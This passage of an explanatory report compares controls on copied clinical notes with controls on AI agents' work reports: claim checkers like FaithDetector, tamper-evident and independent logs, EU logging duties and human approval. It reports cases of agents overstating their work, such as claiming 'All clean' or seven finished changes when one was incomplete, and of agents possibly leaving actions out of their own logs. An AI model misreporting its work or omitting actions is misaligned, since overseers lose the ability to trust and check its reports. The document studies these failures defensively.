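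Monitoring is also difficult without help from the software company. At one large health system, technical staff wrote their own reports to find repeated phrases, according to For The Record, a trade magazine. The reports were often hundreds of pages long, needed checking by hand and contained many false alarms. Epic's character tracking solves much of that problem, but Dean knew of very few organizations that used such tools systematically to teach doctors. Robert Dowling, a consultant, told MDedge that he knew of no practices doing so, and said there was "little appetite" for new enforcement.

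### Feedback, lectures and a second person

Feedback on individual notes has produced some of the largest effects, though mostly in studies that weren't about copying. Lorenzetti and colleagues searched for studies through March 2015 and found 19 on improving doctors' notes in emergency departments. Ten reported improvements across several measures, and nine had mixed results. Many used paper charts. The studies were too different to combine, so individual examples are more informative.

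| Study | Control | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1994 | Individual feedback and group discussion | Notes on head injuries that included a coma score rose from 40% to 90% |
| United States, 2012 | Emails from billing coders | Notes on intensive care admissions that included critical care time rose from 18% to 64% |
| United States, 2014 | A one-hour lecture | Notes that recorded tenderness in the lower right abdomen rose from 36% to 44%, which could be chance |
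| Belgium, 2011 | A short list of questions about drugs | Drugs missing from the doctor's history fell from 17% to 9% |
| Australia, 2009 | A pharmacist compiled the drug history before the doctor saw the patient | Patients with an unintended discrepancy in their drug history fell from 79% to 3% |

Feedback worked much better than the lecture. In the British study, the improvement remained two to three months after the last feedback session, a longer follow-up than in most of these studies. Education and reminders also failed to change notes on childhood asthma at an Australian hospital, but a compulsory form improved 8 of 19 items. Robert Hirschtick, a retired teaching physician who has written about copying, told MDedge that doctors sent on an online course want to finish it rather than learn from it.

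But in the British study and the American feedback study, researchers checked whether an item was in the note but not whether it was true. A doctor who learns that her notes lack a coma score may start assessing patients for it, or may start writing down a score without a proper assessment. In a hospital with many false attestations, feedback about missing items could lead to even more false attestations.

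The Belgian and Australian studies provide stronger evidence because they measured accuracy. In Belgium, pharmacists interviewed the patients separately, and the researchers counted the drugs doctors had missed. In Australia, pharmacists compiled each patient's drug history and checked it with the patient's own pharmacy. Missed doses of the patients' usual drugs also fell, from an average of 1.04 to none, so this control improved care as well as the record. The study compared only 29 patients with 45 others, and Lorenzetti and colleagues gave it 13 out of 27 for quality. It also covered only one part of the record, the drug list, though an outdated line there can do great harm.

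Neither result depended on how the doctor's text got into the note. The Australian pharmacists consulted a source outside the note, which would expose copied and typed errors equally well. They also had time set aside for the work. Hospitals would have to pay for that time, whereas a template costs little once built.

Researchers tend to measure what interests whoever runs the project. The only randomized trial in the review compared a commercial template with plain paper and measured treatment time and billing. Treatment time did not change significantly, but the average bill rose from about $108 to $137. In another study, lectures, reminders and weekly feedback together raised residents' billings from $304 to $354 an hour. Both results are evidence that controls can change what doctors write, but neither shows that the notes became more reliable.

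### Patients who read their own notes

Patients can check some statements that no colleague or computer can, such as whether the doctor examined them. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed patients at three American health systems in 2017 (*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, 2020). Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had found a mistake other than a spelling error. Of those, 2,043 considered the mistake serious, including 480 who considered it very serious.

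| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 27.5% | A record of lung cancer in a patient who had once had a collapsed lung |
| Medical history | 23.9% | No hand pain recorded for a pianist who had come because of it |
| Drugs or allergies | 14.0% | An infusion dose that was wrong by a factor of ten |
| Physical examination | 6.7% | Examinations that, according to the patient, nobody did |
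| Events at the visit | 6.7% | A discussion of an injection's risks that the patient said never happened |
| Wrong patient | 6.5% | A woman described as a man with a history of binge drinking |

Some reports led to quick corrections, and at least one apparently changed a patient's treatment. A patient with cancer noticed that the full pathology report listed three affected lymph nodes, while its summary listed two. The physician had read only the summary and revised the treatment plan after the patient pointed out the difference.

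Other patients could not get their records corrected. One wrote that the record was "STILL wrong" after repeated attempts, some learned that staff could not correct the error, and others received no answer. Bell and colleagues did not count how many mistakes were corrected or compare the patients' reports with the records, so some of the 4,830 reports may have been disagreements or misunderstandings.

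The true share of patients who find errors could be higher or lower, because only 21.7% of the people invited answered the survey. But *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* found a similar share, with 79 of 445 patients (17.8%) having noticed errors in their records. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* examined 1,655 comments that patients had added to their records. Of these, 590 concerned errors, missing information or disagreements, including one that corrected a note naming the wrong foot.

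Patients don't all benefit equally from reading their notes. Among those with a master's or doctoral degree, 25.6% reported a mistake, compared with 12.0% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Doctors seem unlikely to make twice as many errors in the notes of better-educated patients, so many patients probably miss mistakes or feel less sure that they have found one. The share reporting a mistake also rose from 9.9% among people who had read one note to 27.0% among those who had read four or more. Long, repetitive notes may therefore weaken this control by discouraging patients from reading.

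Even a prompt correction may not last, because the error can return from other notes that contain the same text.

### One shared record

A single document that everyone edits would avoid that problem, because one correction would reach every reader. In American Medical News (2013), John Halamka, chief information officer at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, complained of "17 pages of replicated and duplicated and challenging-to-read documentation". He proposed replacing separate progress notes with something like a Wikipedia page that doctors edit together. Steinkamp and colleagues proposed a similar shared document nine years later.

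This is the only control here that would remove the main reason for copying, because an allergy, for example, would stay visible without anyone having to paste it. Steinkamp and colleagues measured duplication in existing notes, which supports their account of the problem, but they did not test the remedy. They call for researchers to evaluate alternatives to separate notes.

Problem lists, which are already in use, give some idea of how a shared document could fail. A problem list is a shared list of a patient's diagnoses that clinicians can edit. The man whose record included a cesarean section and a hysterectomy had both on his list for several years, although anyone who opened it could have removed them. If everyone can edit a statement, each doctor may assume that checking it is somebody else's job. The Australian drug histories were more reliable, probably because a particular person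 had to verify them.

### The controls compared

The table leaves out payment reform, after which the average American outpatient note kept growing.

| Control | Evidence and follow-up | Length or copying | Accuracy | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking notes over 70% similar | One hospital, no comparison group, 30 months (Cheng and colleagues) | Copied text fell from 36% to 22%, partly an earlier trend | Not measured | Fewer readmissions, cause unclear; deaths and length of stay unchanged |
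| Templates that import less, with teaching | Before-and-after studies, about three months (Kahn and colleagues, Fish and Nguyen, NYU Langone) | 3% to 45% shorter | Slightly better ratings from graders who were not blinded | Not measured |
| Marking copied text and its source | Expert judgment and interviews (Tsou and colleagues, NIST) | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| Monitoring copying | Figures for one year at one health system (Vawdrey and colleagues) | No estimate of change | No estimate | No estimate |
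| Feedback on notes | Small emergency department studies, up to about three months (Lorenzetti and colleagues) | Missing items recorded two to four times as often | Not measured | Not measured |
| Pharmacist compiles the drug history | 74 patients, five weeks (Lorenzetti and colleagues) | Not measured | Patients with a discrepancy fell from 79% to 3% | Fewer missed doses |
| Patients read their notes | Survey of 22,889 readers (Bell and colleagues) | Not measured | 21% reported a mistake; corrections not counted | Individual reports of changed treatment |
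| One shared record | Proposals (Steinkamp and colleagues, Halamka) | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

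## Which of these controls have been tested on agent-written records?

The best-tested control on agents' own records is a program that compares each claim in a work report with the transcript. It caught about 87% of unfaithful claims, and about 9% of its alarms were false. In another test, a log kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28 changes researchers had planted in the record. The evidence for using provenance comes from doctors' notes rather than agents' records, and the evidence on human sign-off is much weaker.

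### Comparing claims with the transcript

Among the medical controls, accuracy improved most clearly when Australian pharmacists checked drug histories with each patient's own pharmacy, a source outside the doctor's note. For an agent's report, the transcript can serve as the outside source. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a complete work report with the transcript up to that point. The model picks out the claims it can check, looks for the relevant part of the transcript, and gives a verdict on each claim with its evidence and reasons. Its instructions draw on the categories of false claims that the researchers had found in other sessions.

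The researchers tested the program on 409 reports they had already checked by hand. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it flagged (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
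| Missed, out of 100 unfaithful claims | 13 | 40 |
| False alarms raised while catching the others | 9 | 16 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. FaithDetector catches 87 of 100 unfaithful claims and misses 13. If those 87 are 90.93% of its alarms, it raises about 96 alarms, nine of them false. The plain request catches 60 with about 76 alarms, 16 of them false.

FaithDetector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.91% on unfaithful claims and 97.21% on faithful ones. Its macro-F1 of 93.06% is the average of the two, so it somewhat overstates how well FaithDetector finds unfaithful claims.

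The published percentages are consistent with 484 of the 2,356 claims in the test being unfaithful. If so, FaithDetector missed 63 of the unfaithful claims and flagged 463 claims, 42 of them incorrectly. A developer would have had to check slightly more than one flagged claim per report on average.

In one report, the agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", although the user had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this and the plain request did not. In another report, the agent said that an installation command had created a certain file. FaithDetector flagged this claim because nobody had checked that the file existed, but the researchers accepted it because the command normally creates that file. Some of the "false" alarms may therefore reflect a stricter standard of proof than the researchers used.

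The choice of model probably matters too. When Fox and colleagues gave two AI models the same strict instruction for reviewing scribe errors, one found errors in 54.8% of the sampled notes and the other in 27.8%. Yang and colleagues tested FaithDetector with only one model. They also can't tell which part of their procedure helped, because the plain request lacked both the error categories and the requirement to judge each claim.

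A claim checker can't settle a claim if the transcript lacks the evidence, and the researchers left such claims out of the scores. It may also miss a misleading omission, as when the shop agent reported finding no errors in the tax settings without saying it had read only nine of the 12 files. To catch that, a checker would need to compare the report with a list of what the agent should have read.

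The pharmacists' work also led to fewer missed doses, but Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether FaithDetector's alarms change what developers accept. The closest result for agents comes from a different control, tested in the experiment with outdated instructions. Telling agents to read back the stored result and correct it roughly doubled their success.

### Using provenance to remove repeated text

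ECRI's experts wanted readers to be able to see where copied text came from. TRACE, by Cahoon and colleagues, uses the same information to delete templated text and all but the first copy of each repeated passage before a language model reads the record.

In Mrs. Hale's record, for instance, the template's examination paragraph would disappear. The copied plan with "will obtain MRI" would remain only in Monday's note, where the date shows it was Monday's plan. TRACE can therefore reduce confusion from temporal errors without detecting them. But her penicillin allergy would also remain only in Monday's note, so a model that read just the latest note would miss it.

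TRACE saves money by giving the model less to read. In the sample of 1,000 Stanford patients, it removed an average of about 220,000 tokens per patient. At September 2026 prices, that would save $0.17 to $2.20 each time a model read a patient's full record, depending on the model. If staff asked one question per visit, the hospital would save $1.00 million to $13.58 million over three years. Processing the existing notes would cost about $13,400, plus $1,200 a year for new ones. These projections assume that the model reads the entire record for every question. Many tools would read summaries or selected notes instead, so the real savings could be much smaller.

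TRACE loses some information. Two physicians who did not know how the researchers had selected the passages reviewed text that TRACE had identified as templated. They judged that between 0.3% and 6.6% of the characters were the author's own words. TRACE may also delete a standard phrase that a doctor chose deliberately after examining the patient, because the wording is the same whether or not the doctor did the examination.

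The deletions had little effect on how well models found facts in the notes, and deleting the same amount of text at random did more damage. When predicting which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days, models using the shortened notes identified more of those patients but also raised more false alarms. When predicting severe bleeding after childbirth, they missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms. Cahoon and colleagues concluded that overall performance was not meaningfully worse, but they chose their tolerance of five percentage points after seeing their first results.

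A second study suggests that separating old text from new can improve a model's decisions. Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, trained a program to choose ventilator settings from intensive care records. One version sorted the sentences in each note into new ones and ones that had appeared in recent notes, and used the two groups as separate inputs. By several statistical estimates, this version would score higher on a measure of oxygen levels and gentle settings than versions that used unsorted notes or no notes. The estimates come from old records, the program did not treat any patients, and a higher score does not guarantee that more patients would survive.

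Both studies used notes written by clinicians, so they do not show that the same methods work on agents' notes. Epic can list a note's sources because clinicians insert text with its tools, but an agent that repeats yesterday's note generates the words again, so there is no paste for the software to record. TRACE's search for recurring passages would still find exact repeats, but not reworded ones.

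The software around an agent could instead record which earlier notes the agent had read before it wrote a new one. Agents could also show their sources in their reports. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied", and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. If the agent had quoted that line beside its claim, the user could have seen that the line did not rule out errors. Yang and colleagues recommend this kind of report but have not tested it. Liu's agents did slightly worse when they had to mark in their handoff notes what they had verified.

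### Logs that the agent does not write

An append-only log lets software add entries but not change old ones. Each entry usually includes a hash of the previous entry, which is a short value computed from that entry's text. If anyone alters the text, its hash no longer matches the stored one, so the tampering can be detected.

Suppose entry 40 in the shop agent's log says a test failed, and someone changes it to "passed". The hash of entry 40 will no longer match the copy in entry 41. That person could also rewrite entry 41 and all the later entries, so an outside party needs to keep a copy of the latest hash. A digital signature adds evidence of which system wrote an entry. The method is well established, since public logs of this type already protect websites' security certificates. According to *Right to History* (2026), a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

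Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built such a log for agents in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Each entry has fields for the action the agent proposed, any rule check or human approval, what ran, what changed, and which sources the agent had used. In simulated work, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and raised no false alarms. It added a median of 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per action, or about half a second and 5 megabytes for 10,000 actions.

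The separate fields also made the log easier to search. Searching them for the safety rules that had applied to an action returned only relevant results, while an ordinary text search for the same information returned about 77 results for each relevant one.

However, the system protects only what reaches the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not try to guarantee that every action is logged, and they can't guarantee that new entries are true once an attacker controls the computer. A signed log could therefore contain a statement that was false when written and has not been altered since, much as a health record can preserve a template's false "No leg swelling".

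As a remedy, *Hearsay* (2026) describes keeping a second log outside the harness, the software that runs the agent. This log captures every request the harness sends to the model and every reply. A program then compares the two records to find anything the harness's record omits, invents or rewrites. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports a test with 28 planted omissions and inventions. The second log exposed all of them, while a hash chain on the harness's own record exposed none, because a hash chain can reveal only changes made after an entry was written. The test did not measure how often omissions and inventions occur in ordinary use.

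In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the independent writer is the service that the agent contacts. A bank's computer, for example, would sign a receipt for each payment request from an agent and send an encrypted copy to the agent's owner. Figuera measured the speed of the encryption and signatures but did not test whether the receipts help anyone find false reports.

Someone also has to read the second record. The nurses' accurate notes did not prevent the motorcycle patient's paralysis.

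### What a log can and cannot prove

Zhao uses an invented case to show how much an auditor can conclude from several logs. In the case, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its written rule for emails with attachments requires approval of the recipient and the exact file before sending. Three systems keep records: the agent, a server that stores approvals, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

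| Email | What the records contain | Did it follow the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three records agree on the recipient and file, and the approval came first | Yes |
| Second | The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the complete approval log has no entry | No |
| Third | The agent's entry lacks an identifier, and the approval log for that hour is lost | Undecided |
| Fourth | The gateway delivered it, but the agent's signed log has no entry for it | Undecided, because a person may have used the same account |

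The second email alone disproves the firm's claim for that month. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every delivered email with an approval and know that no email could bypass the gateway. Zhao proves mathematically, under stated assumptions, that an auditor can never confirm such a claim from the agent's records alone, because the agent could have left out one forbidden email and the remaining records would look the same.

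Even the complete records for the first email prove only that someone using an authorized account approved it before the gateway delivered it. The approver may not have opened the attachment, which may contain a mistake. Similarly, a log can prove that an agent ran 225 tests without showing that they were the right tests. Most of what examiners cited from the outside log in *Hearsay* was the agent's own words, and that log, too, proves only that the agent produced them.

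### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording ..." throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and monitor its operation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Organizations that use such a system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (European Commission, *Article 26*).

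These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation of July 8, 2026, published on EUR-Lex, sets two dates:

- December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain systems for hiring or credit scoring.
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The rules generally apply to a high-risk system put on the market before its compliance date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design doesn't change. Whether an agent is covered depends on its use, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the online shop's coding agent.

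Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not list the actions a log must contain or require an independent party to write the log. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps, but Zhao found that the European and international standards on AI logging were still awaiting final approval in September 2026. American hospitals' experience suggests that such details matter, since most of their audit logs in 2013 did not record whether someone had typed or pasted an entry.

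### Do people catch errors before they approve?

Many AI products rely on a person to approve the output, as hospitals rely on doctors to sign notes. Fox and colleagues proposed testing how many known errors clinicians correct but did not run the test, so their audit can't show how many errors a signing clinician would have caught.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) offers indirect evidence from AI-drafted replies to patients. Clinicians had used 132 of 1,570 drafts and discarded the rest. An AI checker later found 36 errors in the drafts they used (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the discarded ones (0.69 per draft). A random selection of 132 drafts would have contained about 86 errors.

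This suggests that clinicians avoided some bad drafts, but there are other explanations. For example, simple questions may be easier for AI to answer correctly, and the drafts that answer them may also be more convenient to use. The figures describe the drafts, so clinicians may have corrected some of the 36 errors before sending the messages. An automatic checker flagged the errors, and it could have missed some or raised false alarms.

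A few subtle errors were more common in the drafts that clinicians used. For example, failures to recognize that a patient needed more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common, but that difference amounts to only one or two messages out of 132 and could easily be chance. If it is real, it would fit the idea that people notice odd statements more readily than missing ones.

The evidence is even weaker for agents' work reports. Developers' complaints in Yang and colleagues' study show that people catch some false claims, but there is no count of those they accepted. Researchers could test whether FaithDetector's alarms help by planting false claims in reports, showing the alarms to half of the developers, and comparing which false claims each group accepted.

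Zhao warns that asking a person to confirm every action may encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Zhao suggests having the person approve a limited batch of actions once instead, such as sending several named documents to one recipient, but did not test whether people review batches more carefully. People could also approve a batch carelessly, and each careless approval would then affect more actions.

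### The remaining medical controls

The other medical controls also have possible equivalents for agents. "Untested" in the table means none of the studies discussed so far measured the effect.

| Control in medicine | Possible equivalent for agents | Evidence on agents' records |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking heavily copied notes | Rejecting a handoff note that repeats too much of the last one | Untested |
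| Templates that import less | A fixed form for the agent's notes | Mixed: a database designed for the questions helped, but structured permission records let through more unauthorized requests |
| Highlighting copied text | Marking statements that an agent took from an earlier note | Untested |
| Monitoring how much doctors copy | Tracking how often each model makes unfaithful claims | Several studies have measured rates; the effect of tracking them is untested |
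| Feedback on individual notes | Returning flagged claims to the agent before it delivers its report | Untested |
| Patients reading their notes | Users reading agents' reports | Users catch some false claims; the share they miss is unknown |
| One shared record | Notes that successive agents update in place | Outdated permissions often survived the updates |

A block on repeated text seems poorly suited to agents. A model can reword a note in seconds to get below a similarity limit, and some text, such as a line giving the location of the tax rates, should stay the same until the facts change. Writing each note from the full record has better support, since it recovered much of the information that chains of agents had lost.

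Feedback is more promising but could backfire. In medicine, telling doctors which items were missing may have encouraged some to record examinations they had not done. An agent that gets feedback only on false claims could instead learn to say as little as possible. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that reported adding an explanatory label in seven places on a website when one was unfinished. Withdrawing the whole statement would remove the error but also hide the six finished changes. They propose scoring three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious, so that only the accurate report earns full marks for honesty.
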